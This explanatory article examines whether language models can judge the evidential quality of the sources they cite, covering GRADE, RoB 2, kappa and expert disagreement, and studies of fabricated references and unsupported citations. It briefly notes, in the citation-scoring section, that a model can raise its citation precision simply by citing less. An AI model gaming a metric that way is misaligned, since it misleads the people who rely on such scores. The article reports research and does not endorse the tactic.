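# Can language models reliably grade the evidential quality of the sources they cite?

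## What does it mean to grade a source?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now answer many factual questions with citations, which let readers check the answers. Grading a source also requires judging its evidential quality, which is how far the research justifies confidence in the claim. Medical researchers have formal schemes for this, such as RoB 2 for single randomized trials and GRADE for all the studies on an outcome, so most tests of models as graders use medical sources.

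*Do ChatGPT and Gemini Provide Appropriate Recommendations* compares chatbot answers with surgeons' guidelines. When researchers asked about knee ligament injuries, Gemini, Google's model, stated as fact that an extra repair on the outer side of the knee (a lateral extra-articular procedure) makes a second reconstruction of the anterior cruciate ligament (ACL) less likely to fail. It linked to a paper in PubMed, the main index of medical research.

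A careful reader checks whether the source exists, whether it supports the sentence, and how strong the research is. Here the source exists. Gemini took the claim from a line that begins with the word "Hypothesis", where researchers write down what they expect to find. The paper's results did back the claim, so the citation is correct, but only by coincidence. Neither the sentence nor the link shows how strong the research is. To judge that, the reader would want to know whether surgeons chose patients for the extra repair at random or by judgment, how many knees they operated on, and how long they followed the patients afterwards.

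### Why one check does not settle the next

Peng and Feng (2026), in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, separate the same questions and observe that a displayed citation often shows only that a source exists, and sometimes doesn't show even that reliably. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025), which describes a method for stress-testing medical chatbots, gives the errors at each stage separate codes. One is for a reference to a journal that never existed ("J Imaginary Med"), another is for a real vitamin C paper attached to a claim about bipolar disorder, and another is for a real trial that found no benefit but is cited as proof of a large one. The vitamin C paper and the misreported trial would both pass a check that only looked them up in a database.

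A source on the same topic as a claim is also easy to mistake for one that supports it. A paper may be about the right disease but never mention the percentage the model cites it for. *MedProbeBench* (2026), a test of machine-written medical guidelines, therefore instructs its LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's output) to look for evidence of the specific claim and to reject sources that only cover the same topic.

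Whether a source supports a statement is a separate question from whether the statement is true. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) entered 3,611 health questions into Google in September 2026 and examined its AI Overviews, the summaries that Gemini writes above the search results. One parent's question was whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which appeared on none of the pages it cited. The share of an overview's statements that its citations supported had almost no correlation with how well the overview met physicians' criteria for accuracy and completeness (0.01, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Overviews with no citations scored about as well as the others. The researchers suggest that the model may sometimes write its answer first and look for matching pages afterwards,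 though their data can't show whether it does. Most of the scoring was automated, and scoring errors could hide a modest correlation. A faint one, 0.06, did appear on shorter questions.

### What makes research strong

Study design matters most, because it determines which other explanations a result leaves open. In a randomized trial, researchers assign people to treatments by chance, so any differences between the groups at the start are due to luck. A trial can still mislead if many participants drop out, or if the people measuring the outcome know who received which treatment. A cohort study follows people who already differ in some exposure, such as smoking, and compares what happens to them. It can address questions that no ethical trial could, but people who take vitamins may also exercise more, and researchers may then credit the vitamins with a benefit that came from exercise. A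 case report describes a single patient. It may be the earliest warning of a rare side effect, but it cannot show that a treatment caused a recovery, because it has no comparison group. A systematic review finds, appraises and combines all the studies on a question by a method fixed in advance. It usually sits at the top of rankings of evidence, but combining badly run trials does not correct their flaws.

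Sources that differ in evidential quality can look much alike in a reference list. *Utility of large language models as information tools for nursing care* compared the sources that two older models cited on gout. DeepSeek-R1 cited 25 sources, 4 of which contained false information. The other 21 included 8 clinical guidelines, 3 case reports and 2 items from social media.

The smaller a study's sample, the more of its result could be due to chance. If 6 of 10 patients recover on a drug and 3 of 10 recover on a placebo, the drug group has 30 more recoveries per hundred patients, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 12 fewer to 72 more. The method used to calculate a 95% confidence interval would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. With 1,000 patients in each group and the same recovery rates, the interval shrinks to between 26 and 34 more. Its width is inversely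 proportional to the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people.

A reader can catch some bad numbers with arithmetic. For a simple percentage, the 95% interval is approximately p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the proportion and n is the number of people. At 75% and 2,400 people, the interval should be about 3.5 percentage points wide. Pradhan and Goley (2026) planted one only 0.06 points wide, nearly sixty times too narrow, in the sources they gave to models in *Trust, but Don't Verify*. Even a correctly calculated interval accounts only for chance, so a cohort of a million people can yield a very precise estimate of the wrong thing.

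Peer review means that other researchers assessed the paper before a journal published it. It catches some errors, so it is useful to know when a paper hasn't had it. But reviewers seldom rerun the analysis, and weak studies do pass review. A preprint (a paper posted before review) can also be sound.

Replication means that somebody repeated the study and got a similar result, which makes it less likely that the original result was a fluke or a quirk of one laboratory. Medical history shows the need for it. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) draws on a catalogue of 395 medical practices that were standard until a randomized trial overturned them. Counting replications can also mislead, because five papers may analyze the same patient records or share the same flaw, and a failed replication may have been too small to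 detect the effect.

There is no single agreed list of such features. *Kurate* (Vowels and Cummins, 2026), a system that uses language models to assess published studies, scores eight dimensions, including statistical power (whether a study is large enough to detect the effect it looks for), selective reporting and conflicts of interest, but not peer review or replication. Some tests of "source quality" measure something else. Agnoli and colleagues applied criteria to web pages that mostly concern whether a page names its authors, gives dates, lists references and discloses funding, all of which a page can do while reporting a very weak study.

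### Stating a grade, using it, and conveying it

A model might grade a source correctly when asked, take the source's quality into account when answering, or show the reader how strong the evidence is. Tests often don't separate these abilities, although a model can have one without the others.

Tayebi Arasteh tested how accurately models state grades. The study gave short clinical claims to 22 freely downloadable models, all small or old by the standards of late 2026, and asked each to rate the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. The median model was right 22.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A simple statistical classifier trained on the models' internal activations reached about 47%, so the activations contained information that the stated grades did not reflect, although much of it came from the wording of the claims. The test was harsh because the models saw only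 the claim, not the study behind it, and about 96% of the "correct" grades came from dividing an automatic score for risk of bias (the chance that flaws in a study pushed its result away from the truth) into bands. The poor results are therefore weak evidence about how a current model would perform with the full paper.

To test whether a model uses source quality, researchers can change the quality and see whether the model's answer changes. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, wrote scenarios in which two sources disagree and one has a better record of accuracy. They asked models which source had the better record, asked separately which claim to back, and then swapped the records. Qwen3.8-27B identified the more reliable source 99.5% of the time, but the swap had no net effect on which claims it backed. GPT-6 Sol identified the better source every time and switched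 sides every time. A record of accuracy is a simpler cue than a study's design, but a test of recognition alone would have rated the two models about the same.

Pradhan and Goley found the same gap within a single answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to estimate a customer retention rate from four sources. Most of the thread pointed to about 82%, while one analyst gave 49% with an impossibly narrow confidence interval. The model's reasoning described the interval as suspicious, but its final estimate was 52 to 55%.

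Conversely, a model's behavior can follow a feature of quality even when nobody has asked it for a grade. In *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that each doubling of a trial's size raised by 50% the odds that GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro would cite it. This might reflect some sensitivity to sample size, but it might equally come from search tools that rank large trials higher.

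Whether an answer conveys the quality of its evidence depends on its wording. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, had models search the web and write conclusions, then compared these with the conclusions of Cochrane systematic reviews. In 18 of the 20 work logs they read closely, the model made mistakes when combining the evidence, such as overstating evidence that was "very uncertain".

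Adding the same "may" to every sentence doesn't help the reader tell which sentences to rely on. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives a low score to generic hedges, such as advice to consult a doctor, and a higher score to confidence that is proportionate to the evidence. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) makes the related point that the level of a model's confidence matters less than whether it rises and falls with the quality of the evidence.

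Hedging also makes it hard to tell which ability has failed, because a model that never weighed the evidence would produce the same noncommittal paragraph as one that weighed it but didn't state its judgment. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, gave eight models sets of conflicting abstracts in which expert reviewers judged one side clearly better supported. Even when a label identified the type of conflict, the models matched the reviewers' conclusion in only 4% to 34% of cases, and 69% of the failures came from refusing to commit to a main conclusion.

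### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually compare a model's grades with those of experts. The obvious measure is accuracy, the share of items on which the two agree, but it can make a bad grader look much better than it is. If experts call 85 of 100 trials "low risk", a program that prints "low risk" every time is 85% accurate, even though it misses all 15 trials that the experts graded differently.

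Kappa, or Cohen's kappa in full, is a measure of agreement that subtracts what chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance. The program that always prints "low risk" scores exactly 0. Now take two raters who agree on 80 of 100 trials, each of whom calls 85 of them low risk. Their ratings must fall like this:

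| | Rater B: low risk | Rater B: not low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: low risk | 75 | 10 |
| Rater A: not low risk | 10 | 5 |

If each rater distributed those labels at random, both would say "low risk" for 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 of the trials, and both would say "not low risk" for 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.745. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.055 / 0.255, or about 0.22. If each rater had called half the trials low risk, chance agreement would have been 0.5, and the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6.

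Kappa also varies between published studies with similar percentage agreement. Agnoli and colleagues' automatic scorer of web pages agreed with human coders 84% of the time, with a kappa of 0.68. In *Clinical and healthcare systems-level interventions for postpartum hemorrhage prevention and management*, a systematic review, the two main reviewers agreed on 82% of titles and abstracts when deciding which studies to keep, but kappa was only 0.50. The kappa formula implies that chance agreement was about 0.50 for the web pages and 0.64 for the titles and abstracts.

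Some statisticians think kappa is too low when most cases fall into one category. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* shows that the problem becomes evident once one category contains more than 60% of cases, and *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* includes a case in which raters mostly agree but kappa is negative. An alternative called AC1 estimates chance agreement differently and stays closer to the raw percentage of agreement. For the two raters above, AC1 is about 0.73, while kappa is 0.22. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* reports that Gwet, the statistician who developed AC1, considers the overall frequencies of the labels the wrong basis for estimating chance agreement.

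For grading sources, though, kappa's severity has some merit. At least one rater flagged 25 of the 100 trials, but both flagged only 5. The flagged trials are the ones a reader most needs to know about, and the 80% figure hides the disagreement over them. It is best to have the percentage, the kappa and the full table together. With more than two grades, plain kappa treats a disagreement between "high" and "moderate" as just as bad as one between "high" and "very low", so researchers often use a weighted version that penalizes larger disagreements more.

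A kappa of 1 is not a realistic target when experts disagree with each other. Jung and colleagues had two doctors label whether individual statements matched a Cochrane review, and the doctors' kappa with each other was 0.52. The LLM judge's kappa with the doctors averaged 0.51.

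## How do experts grade evidence, and how often do they agree?

Medical reviewers usually rate each trial first, often with RoB 2, and then use GRADE to rate the certainty of all the evidence on one outcome, such as death or pain. More than 100 organizations, including the World Health Organization, have adopted GRADE, according to *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024), a chapter of the handbook for Cochrane reviewers. Researchers who test language models often treat published ratings from these tools as the correct answers, which is a problem because a second team of experts would often have given different ratings.

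### GRADE, step by step

A GRADE rating applies to the whole body of evidence on an outcome, not to a single paper. Schünemann and colleagues give the example of nine trials of compression stockings for long flights. The certainty of the evidence is high for blood clots without symptoms, moderate for clots in surface veins, and low for swollen legs, partly because the people measuring the swelling knew who had worn the stockings. A model that cites a single paper therefore has no GRADE rating to report for it, and would have to find a rating for the whole body of evidence or work one out.

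Evidence from randomized trials starts at high. Evidence from observational studies, such as cohort studies and case reports, starts at low, because chance did not decide who got the treatment. Reviewers then consider five reasons to lower the rating:

- Risk of bias: the studies had flaws in how researchers ran them. In a review of surgery for slipped discs, the one trial with long-term results relied on surgeons' own crude ratings of their patients, without blinding, and its method of assigning patients was also open to manipulation. Schünemann and colleagues would take off two levels for this.
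- Inconsistency: the studies' results differ widely and nobody can explain why. If a drug simply works better in sicker people, reviewers can report the two groups separately.
- Indirectness: the studies don't quite address the question. They may have enrolled only people with diabetes, measured bone density when patients care about fractures, or compared two drugs with placebo but never with each other.
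- Imprecision: the confidence interval is so wide that it leaves the practical conclusion open.
- Publication bias: reviewers suspect that studies with disappointing results never appeared.

A serious problem costs one level and a very serious one costs two, but no evidence can fall below very low.

Reviewers can also raise a rating for three reasons, which mostly apply to observational studies. The first is a large effect, such as a risk ratio above 2 or, better, above 5. The risk ratio is the risk in the treated or exposed group divided by the risk in the comparison group. The second is a dose-response pattern, in which more exposure goes with more of the outcome. The third is that the likely biases would have hidden the effect, as when a drug's users were sicker than other patients at the start and still did better.

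The final rating is one of four levels, and each has its own standard wording. Pacheco, Rêgo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs*, set it out as follows:

| Certainty | Standard wording |
|---|---|
| High | The treatment reduces the risk |
| Moderate | The treatment probably reduces the risk |
| Low | The treatment may reduce the risk |
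| Very low | The effects of the treatment are very uncertain |

Some GRADE documents use "likely" instead of "probably". In both versions, the qualifier indicates the grade, so a summary that changes "may reduce" to "reduces" overstates the grade by two levels.

### A worked example

Suppose three randomized trials, with 412 patients in all, test whether a drug prevents arthritis flares. Of the 207 patients who take the drug, 44 have a flare, compared with 56 of the 205 who don't. The risk ratio is 0.78, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.10. There is no placebo, so the patients know whether they are taking the drug, and they report their own flares.

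A reviewer starts with a rating of high because the trials were randomized. Patients who expected the drug to help may have reported fewer flares, so she lowers the rating one level for risk of bias. The interval runs from a 45% reduction in risk to a 10% increase, so she lowers it another level for imprecision. The three trials studied the right kind of patients and had similar results, and she finds no sign of missing studies. The final rating is low, so she writes that the drug "may reduce" flares.

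Schünemann and colleagues reprint a real case much like this one. Four trials tested whether probiotics prevent diarrhea in children over five who are taking antibiotics. The risk ratio was 0.81 (0.53 to 1.21), and the reviewers rated the evidence low because of bias and imprecision.

A second reviewer could reasonably disagree about the arthritis drug, starting with imprecision. About 273 of every 1,000 patients have a flare without the drug. The risk ratio therefore means 60 fewer flares per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 123 fewer to 27 more. Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 2*, part of a series that restates GRADE's essentials, advise reviewers to compare such numbers with a threshold. The threshold can be zero effect or the smallest difference that patients would consider important. Reviewers often have to estimate that difference themselves, and here it changes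 the result:

| Smallest important difference, per 1,000 | Levels lost for imprecision | Conclusion, after losing one level for bias |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | One | Low: the drug may have an important benefit |
| 20 | Two, because the interval includes an important harm | Very low: the benefit is very uncertain |
| 80 | One | Low: the drug may have little to no benefit |

The reviewers who choose 50 and 80 give the same grade to opposite conclusions, so a program that compared only their grades would count this as agreement.

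Guyatt and colleagues show the same sensitivity in real data on pneumonia, where steroids prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients (interval 6 to 52). Graders would not downgrade this evidence for imprecision if the smallest important difference were 5 deaths per 1,000, but they would lower it one level if that difference were 10.

The second reviewer might also disagree about the blinding. Schünemann and colleagues let reviewers lower the rating by zero or one level for trials with "some concerns" about bias, and by one or two levels for trials at "high" risk. With one level still taken off for imprecision, the arthritis evidence could be rated anywhere from moderate to very low under these rules.

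### How RoB 2 turns answers into a rating

RoB 2 (Sterne, Savović and colleagues, 2019) is meant to make judgments about bias more uniform by dividing them into smaller questions. It is designed to assess a single result of a trial, since one trial may measure deaths well and pain badly. It covers five domains: the randomization process, deviations from the intended treatment, missing outcome data, measurement of the outcome, and selection of the reported result (whether the researchers picked it from several analyses).

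In each domain, the rater answers short and reasonably factual questions with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information". Fixed rules convert the answers into a proposed rating of "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk". The rater can override this proposal but should give a reason. The overall rating is generally the worst domain rating, although "some concerns" in several domains can lead to an overall rating of "high risk".

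RoB 2's questions still require background knowledge. If a report on a large trial from an experienced trials unit doesn't explain how the researchers generated the random sequence, Sterne and colleagues expect the rater to answer "probably yes" when asked whether it was random, not "no information". Although studies have linked funding to trial results, Sterne and colleagues left the funding source out of RoB 2 and expected any bias from it to show up through the five domains, so a model that marks a trial down because a drug company paid for it is not following RoB 2.

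In the arthritis trials, the rating for the measurement domain depends on whether knowing the treatment is likely to have influenced the patients' reports. "Probably yes" leads to high risk and "probably no" to some concerns. Crocker, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-of-bias assessment using Cochrane’s revised tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, had to make this judgment repeatedly in a review of services that help older people stay independent. They worried that they were relying on assumptions instead of evidence. They made "some concerns" their default for unblinded patients who report their own outcomes, but another team could as reasonably choose "high risk".

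Crocker and colleagues had to invent other rules too. The guidance treats a trial more leniently if "nearly all" of its outcome data are available, which they took to mean that at most 5% were missing. On their first reading, almost every result with more missing data was rated high risk, even if equal numbers of patients had died in both groups. They thought this was too harsh, so they added a rule that allowed a rating of "some concerns" if losses were balanced and no more than 45% of the data were missing, a limit they call arbitrary. Even so, they rated 72% of 860 results as high risk and none as low. The work took almost six hours of staff time per trial.

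### How often trained people agree

Agreement was poor in the main reliability study of RoB 2, *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)* (Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues, 2020). Four raters independently judged one outcome in each of 70 randomly selected trials. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.16 for the overall rating (95% interval 0.08 to 0.24). Agreement was highest for randomization, at 0.45, and lowest for deviations from the intended treatment, at 0.04 in trials where the question was the effect of being assigned to that treatment. Their preliminary report on the same study, *Reliability and applicability of the revised Cochrane 'Risk of bias' tool*, describes the raters' expertise as medium to high, but the raters had not practiced together first.

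Practice and written instructions seem to help raters agree. Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2)*, studied four raters working on a review of cannabis for multiple sclerosis. In a practice round on five trials, their kappa was −0.15, slightly worse than chance. They then wrote instructions for answering each of the tool's questions in that review. The practice round and the writing took about 40 hours in total. Kappa was 0.11 for the first five trials they rated afterwards and 0.42 for the other 11. With so few trials and no comparison group, the study can't separate the effect of the instructions from that of experience. Raters who share instructions may also agree with each other but disagree with a team that wrote different ones.

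That probably explains some of the very high kappas in published reviews. For example, *Effectiveness of Adult Health Promotion Interventions Delivered Through Professional Sport* reports a kappa of 0.91 between two reviewers using RoB 2. The reviewers were colleagues working on one topic, so their agreement is weak evidence of whether outsiders would give the same ratings.

A better check is to compare the ratings that two different Cochrane reviews gave the same trials. *Agreement between the Cochrane risk of bias tool and Physiotherapy Evidence Database* did this for up to 74 physical therapy trials rated with the older version of the tool. The reviews agreed well on whether recruiters could foresee which group the next patient would join (90% agreement, kappa 0.82). They agreed on missing data in only 62% of cases (kappa 0.37), and their agreement on the blinding of participants and staff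 was no better than chance (kappa −0.04).

The evidence on GRADE is more mixed. In *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* (Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues, 2013), 10 research methods students and 15 members of the GRADE working group rated the evidence on 16 outcomes, first by overall impression and then with GRADE. On a scale where 1 is perfect, reliability for two raters rose from 0.31 to 0.66 among the students and from 0.27 to 0.72 among the working group. This is good evidence that a structured procedure produces more consistent ratings than expert intuition, although the raters were also assessing the evidence for the second time when they used GRADE. They had just completed two training exercises, and some of GRADE's developers co-wrote the study.

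*From the Trenches* (Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues, 2012) tested GRADE under more ordinary conditions. Pairs of experienced reviewers who had read the guidance applied GRADE to three of their own center's reviews, making 111 assessments in all. The table gives kappas, or percentage agreement where kappa couldn't be calculated because one rater's answers never varied.

| | Bronchiolitis | Rotator cuff tears | Hip fracture pain |
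|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 0.41 | 33% | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Directness | 41% | 100% | 100% |
| Precision | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Overall rating | 0.44 | 58% | 0.18 |

Raters agreed well on consistency in two of the reviews, probably because they could use a standard statistic for how much the trials' results vary. They agreed poorly on precision in all three. They had trouble deciding how large an effect had to be to matter and how many patients were enough, especially when nobody had combined the trials into a single estimate. They also disagreed about the lowest grades. Some thought a single study was enough for "low" and kept "very low" for questions with no evidence. More explicit rules for imprecision appeared 13 years later in Core GRADE.

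### What disagreement means for tests of models

If experts often disagree, a model scored against their ratings can be marked wrong when it is right. To estimate roughly how often, suppose for simplicity that half of all trials are truly at low risk of bias, and that each expert classifies a trial correctly with probability q, making errors independently. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Chance agreement is 0.5, so their kappa with each other is (2q − 1)².

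A perfect grader agrees with an expert whenever the expert is right. If the expert is right with probability q, the grader's kappa with that expert is 2q − 1, which is the square root of the experts' kappa with each other. If the experts' kappa is 0.16, as in the 70-trial study, then q is 0.7 and a perfect grader's kappa with an expert would be only 0.40. If the experts' kappa is 0.42, the perfect grader's would be about 0.65.

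Real ratings have three or four levels, and experts' errors are not independent. If most reviewers mark every unblinded trial as high risk, a model that has learned to do the same could score above this limit without judging evidence any better. So a middling score against one published rating is hard to interpret, and even a high score may partly reflect imitation.

Published ratings normally come from two reviewers who have settled their differences, but Mustafa and colleagues found that discussion in pairs did not improve reliability. *Adherence of systematic reviews to Cochrane RoB2 guidance was frequently poor* (Minozzi, Gonzalez-Lorenzo and colleagues, 2022) found that some published ratings also depart from RoB2's instructions. *Evidence Mapping, Certainty Appraisal, and Acupoint Prescription Pattern Mining of Acupuncture* rated everything again instead of using the GRADE ratings in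 the reviews it summarized, because those reviews might have differed in strictness.

The model and the experts may also have worked from different information. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* (Rose, Bidonde and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's ratings of 75 trials with the consensus ratings in Cochrane reviews. The model saw only each trial's methods section, while the reviewers could also have read the results, the protocol and related papers. Some of the disagreements may therefore come from information the model did not have.

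To rate evidence with GRADE, a model also needs the decisions that reviewers made in advance. *GRADE Meets AI* (Guyatt, 2026) lists choices that a human must make before software can rate the evidence, including the source of the baseline risk, the smallest important difference for each outcome, the statistical model, and the point at which biased trials dominate the evidence. Guyatt, one of GRADE's developers, is building such software and expects it to need "major human input". A test that supplies the trials without these choices partly measures how well the model guesses them.

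A fairer test would have several experts rate the same items independently and report their agreement with each other alongside the model's agreement with them. It would also supply the decision rules and compare answers to the individual questions as well as the final grade, because a model can match the experts' overall rating of "high risk" for the wrong reason.

### Criticisms of GRADE and of fixed hierarchies

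Many critics of evidence hierarchies argue that a study's design is a poor indicator of its quality. Hartling and colleagues point out that, under GRADE, a cohort study that accounts for differences between its groups starts at the same level as a before-and-after comparison in a single group. In their rotator cuff review, they gave the better cohort studies higher grades.

Defenders reply that observational evidence can be rated up from its low start. Cohort studies found that smokers were ten or more times as likely to die of lung cancer, and that heavier smokers were at greater risk. Under GRADE, an effect that large can raise observational evidence to high. Reviewers can also start observational studies at high if they use ROBINS-I, a tool for judging bias in studies without randomization. The higher start changes little in practice, because Schünemann and colleagues advise then lowering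 the rating by two levels for the lack of randomization, and they know of very few exceptions.

The dispute is strongest over modest effects. If a diet appears to cut heart disease by 20%, the observational evidence will usually stay at low certainty, however many people the researchers followed. Nutrition researchers can see this as a penalty for studying a question that trials can hardly answer. But small differences between groups can easily produce a modest effect. Cohort studies once suggested that hormone therapy after menopause protected women's hearts, but a large randomized trial then found no such protection. GRADE's caution seems justified here, provided readers understand that "low certainty" doesn't mean the effect is absent.

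Others complain that randomized trials get too much credit. In a letter responding to *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, 2025), a reader argued that people often use GRADE to lend credibility to flawed clinical studies. Randomized trials start with a high grade, which reviewers can lower by two levels for bias alone. But reviewers have to notice the flaw first, and published reports often leave out the details that would reveal it.

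GRADE can penalize the same problem twice. When trials disagree, the usual way of combining them (a random-effects model) widens the confidence interval, so a reviewer may take off one level for inconsistency and another for the imprecision it caused. Sousa‐Pinto, Bognanni and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the GRADE Domains of Inconsistency and Imprecision*, recalculated 8,703 Cochrane meta-analyses with both this model and a fixed-effect model, whose interval doesn't widen when trials disagree. They counted how many thresholds between trivial, small, moderate and large effects each interval crossed. The random-effects interval crossed at least two in 44% of cases, and the fixed-effect interval did in 11%. They suggest judging imprecision from the fixed-effect interval and inconsistency from the difference between the two counts.

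Another problem is complexity. *Why Core GRADE is needed* acknowledges that after 20 years of separate papers, GRADE's guidance had become outdated and badly organized, and offers the Core GRADE series as the remedy. In *Development of ROBUST-RCT*, Wang, Keitz and colleagues (2025) similarly consider RoB 2 too complicated for the junior reviewers who often do the work. Their replacement has six core items. For each, the rater first records what happened in the trial, such as whether patients were blinded, and then judges how much bias it could have caused. The team dropped one planned item after four of the first five junior testers got it wrong. Each tester assessed a single trial in an interview, so the tests can't show whether raters would agree more often with ROBUST-RCT than with RoB 2.

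The best general defense of GRADE is that it makes disagreements visible. Reviewers have to record why they took off each level, so a reader who thinks the lack of blinding didn't matter can put that level back. Readers can't do this with a bare "low" from an expert or a model.

### What other fields use

Outside medicine, some schemes resemble a simplified hierarchy. The What Works Clearinghouse, run by the US Department of Education, rates individual studies of teaching methods. A randomized experiment with few dropouts can meet its standards "without reservations", while a study that compares existing groups of pupils can at best meet them "with reservations". Criminologists use the Maryland Scientific Methods Scale, which runs from 1 for a simple correlation to 5 for random assignment.

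Climate scientists can't run randomized trials on the whole planet, so the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change bases its confidence in a finding on the quality and amount of evidence and how far it agrees. The panel also uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66%, whereas in GRADE the word means moderate certainty, with no percentage attached. A model that uses both literatures has to distinguish these meanings.

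Particle physicists conventionally announce a discovery only when a result is at least five standard deviations from what they would expect without the new particle. Psychologists have come to rely more on replication and on registering their analysis plans before they collect data. Many economists and historians use no formal scale and argue about the strength of each study or document.

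## Do cited sources support the claims attached to them?

Rating the quality of a source helps a reader only if the source, read by itself, supports the claim that cites it. Researchers have measured this citation support many times. For well-known models, the share of claims that pass ranges from under 40% to nearly 80%, and much of that variation comes from differences in how researchers count.

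### How researchers score support

The usual definition of support comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2023). Under this definition, a statement is "attributable to identified sources" if an ordinary reader would accept it with the words "according to this source" in front. A false statement therefore passes if its source contains the same falsehood.

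Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) automated a similar test in ALCE, a benchmark described in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. Models answer questions and cite passages from a fixed collection, and a second model decides whether the cited passages imply each statement. Two of ALCE's scores concern citations:

- Citation recall is the share of statements that their cited passages, taken together, fully support.
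- Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute something. A citation counts if the statement has full support and the cited passage either supports it alone or supplies a part that the other citations lack.

Suppose a model writes five statements about an arthritis drug and attaches six citations:

| Statement | Sources cited | Do they support it? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
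| 1 | A | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| 2 | B | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| 3 | C | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| 4 | D and E | Yes, but D does so alone, and E only mentions the drug | 1 of 2 |
| 5 | F | No | 0 of 1 |

Recall is 4/5, or 0.80, and precision is 4/6, or 0.67. The citation to E doesn't count towards precision because it is redundant. If E had also reported the whole result, both citations would count and precision would be 0.83. Deleting the citation to F would raise precision to 0.80, but statement 5 would still lack support, so a model can improve its precision just by citing less.

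Later work often keeps these names but changes the scoring rules. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) is a method for training deep research agents, models that search the web over many steps and write a report with citations. Its judge gives zero recall to a factual sentence that needs a citation and has none. For precision, it accepts a citation even if the source supports only "some key points" of the sentence. Source F would then count if it supported half of statement 5, and precision would be 0.83 with recall unchanged. None of these scores measures whether a supporting study is strong enough evidence for the claim.

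### Does the source exist?

Without web search, models still often invent references. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages from biomedical papers and asked models to supply it. In 55.4% of 24,518 responses, the title of the suggested reference matched no paper in any of four bibliographic indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time, and 21.3% of the references it did give were fabricated.

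Models can also get the details wrong when they cite a real paper. GPT-5.5 named a real paper with a working identifier in 75.8% of responses but got the journal, year and authors all right in only 48.1%. Across the 26 models, the typical error was a correct first author followed by invented coauthors. The test was hard because 50 of the 69 passages were published with a fabricated reference, so for those there was no original paper to find.

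The problem also occurs outside medicine. In *Citing Less Critically* (2026), six models filled in 63,944 missing citations in scientific papers. The share of their references that matched a real work in a large database ranged from 39.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 81.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Of 100 unmatched titles checked from GPT-5.1, 79 were fabricated or garbled versions of real titles.

Most of these invented sources disappear when models can search. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) tested three freely downloadable models (GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4) on unsolved biomedical questions and let them query ten biomedical databases. Only 0.7% of the 4,863 identifiers they cited led to no record. But about 15% of GLM-5.1's identifiers failed, mostly trial registration numbers that it had produced from memory. Jeong's first count of fabrications was more than ten times too high because the checking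 program had treated temporary refusals by the databases as missing records.

Web addresses fail more often than database identifiers, and a dead link may once have worked. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) looked up dead links in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and classed an address as fabricated if the archive had no copy. It tested ten systems from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all from 2024 or 2025. Between 3.0% and 13.3% of the addresses were fabricated, and between 5.4% and 18.5% were dead for any reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research agent, which gave 113 addresses per question, did worst. OpenAI's agent fabricated only 3.5%, and most of its dead links were to pages that had once existed. Rao and colleagues call their rates conservative, but the rates could be too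 high, because a real page that the archive never saved would also count as fabricated.

Fabricated addresses are fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 a tool for checking links, each model's share of dead links fell below 1%. The much smaller GPT-5 nano also called the tool but kept generating addresses the tool had just flagged.

### Does the source back the claim?

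Checking whether a source supports a claim is harder to automate. One of Jeong's models wrote, roughly correctly, that a vaccine was about 91% effective against symptomatic COVID-19, and it named the right trial. But the identifier it gave leads to an eye study with no mention of a vaccine.

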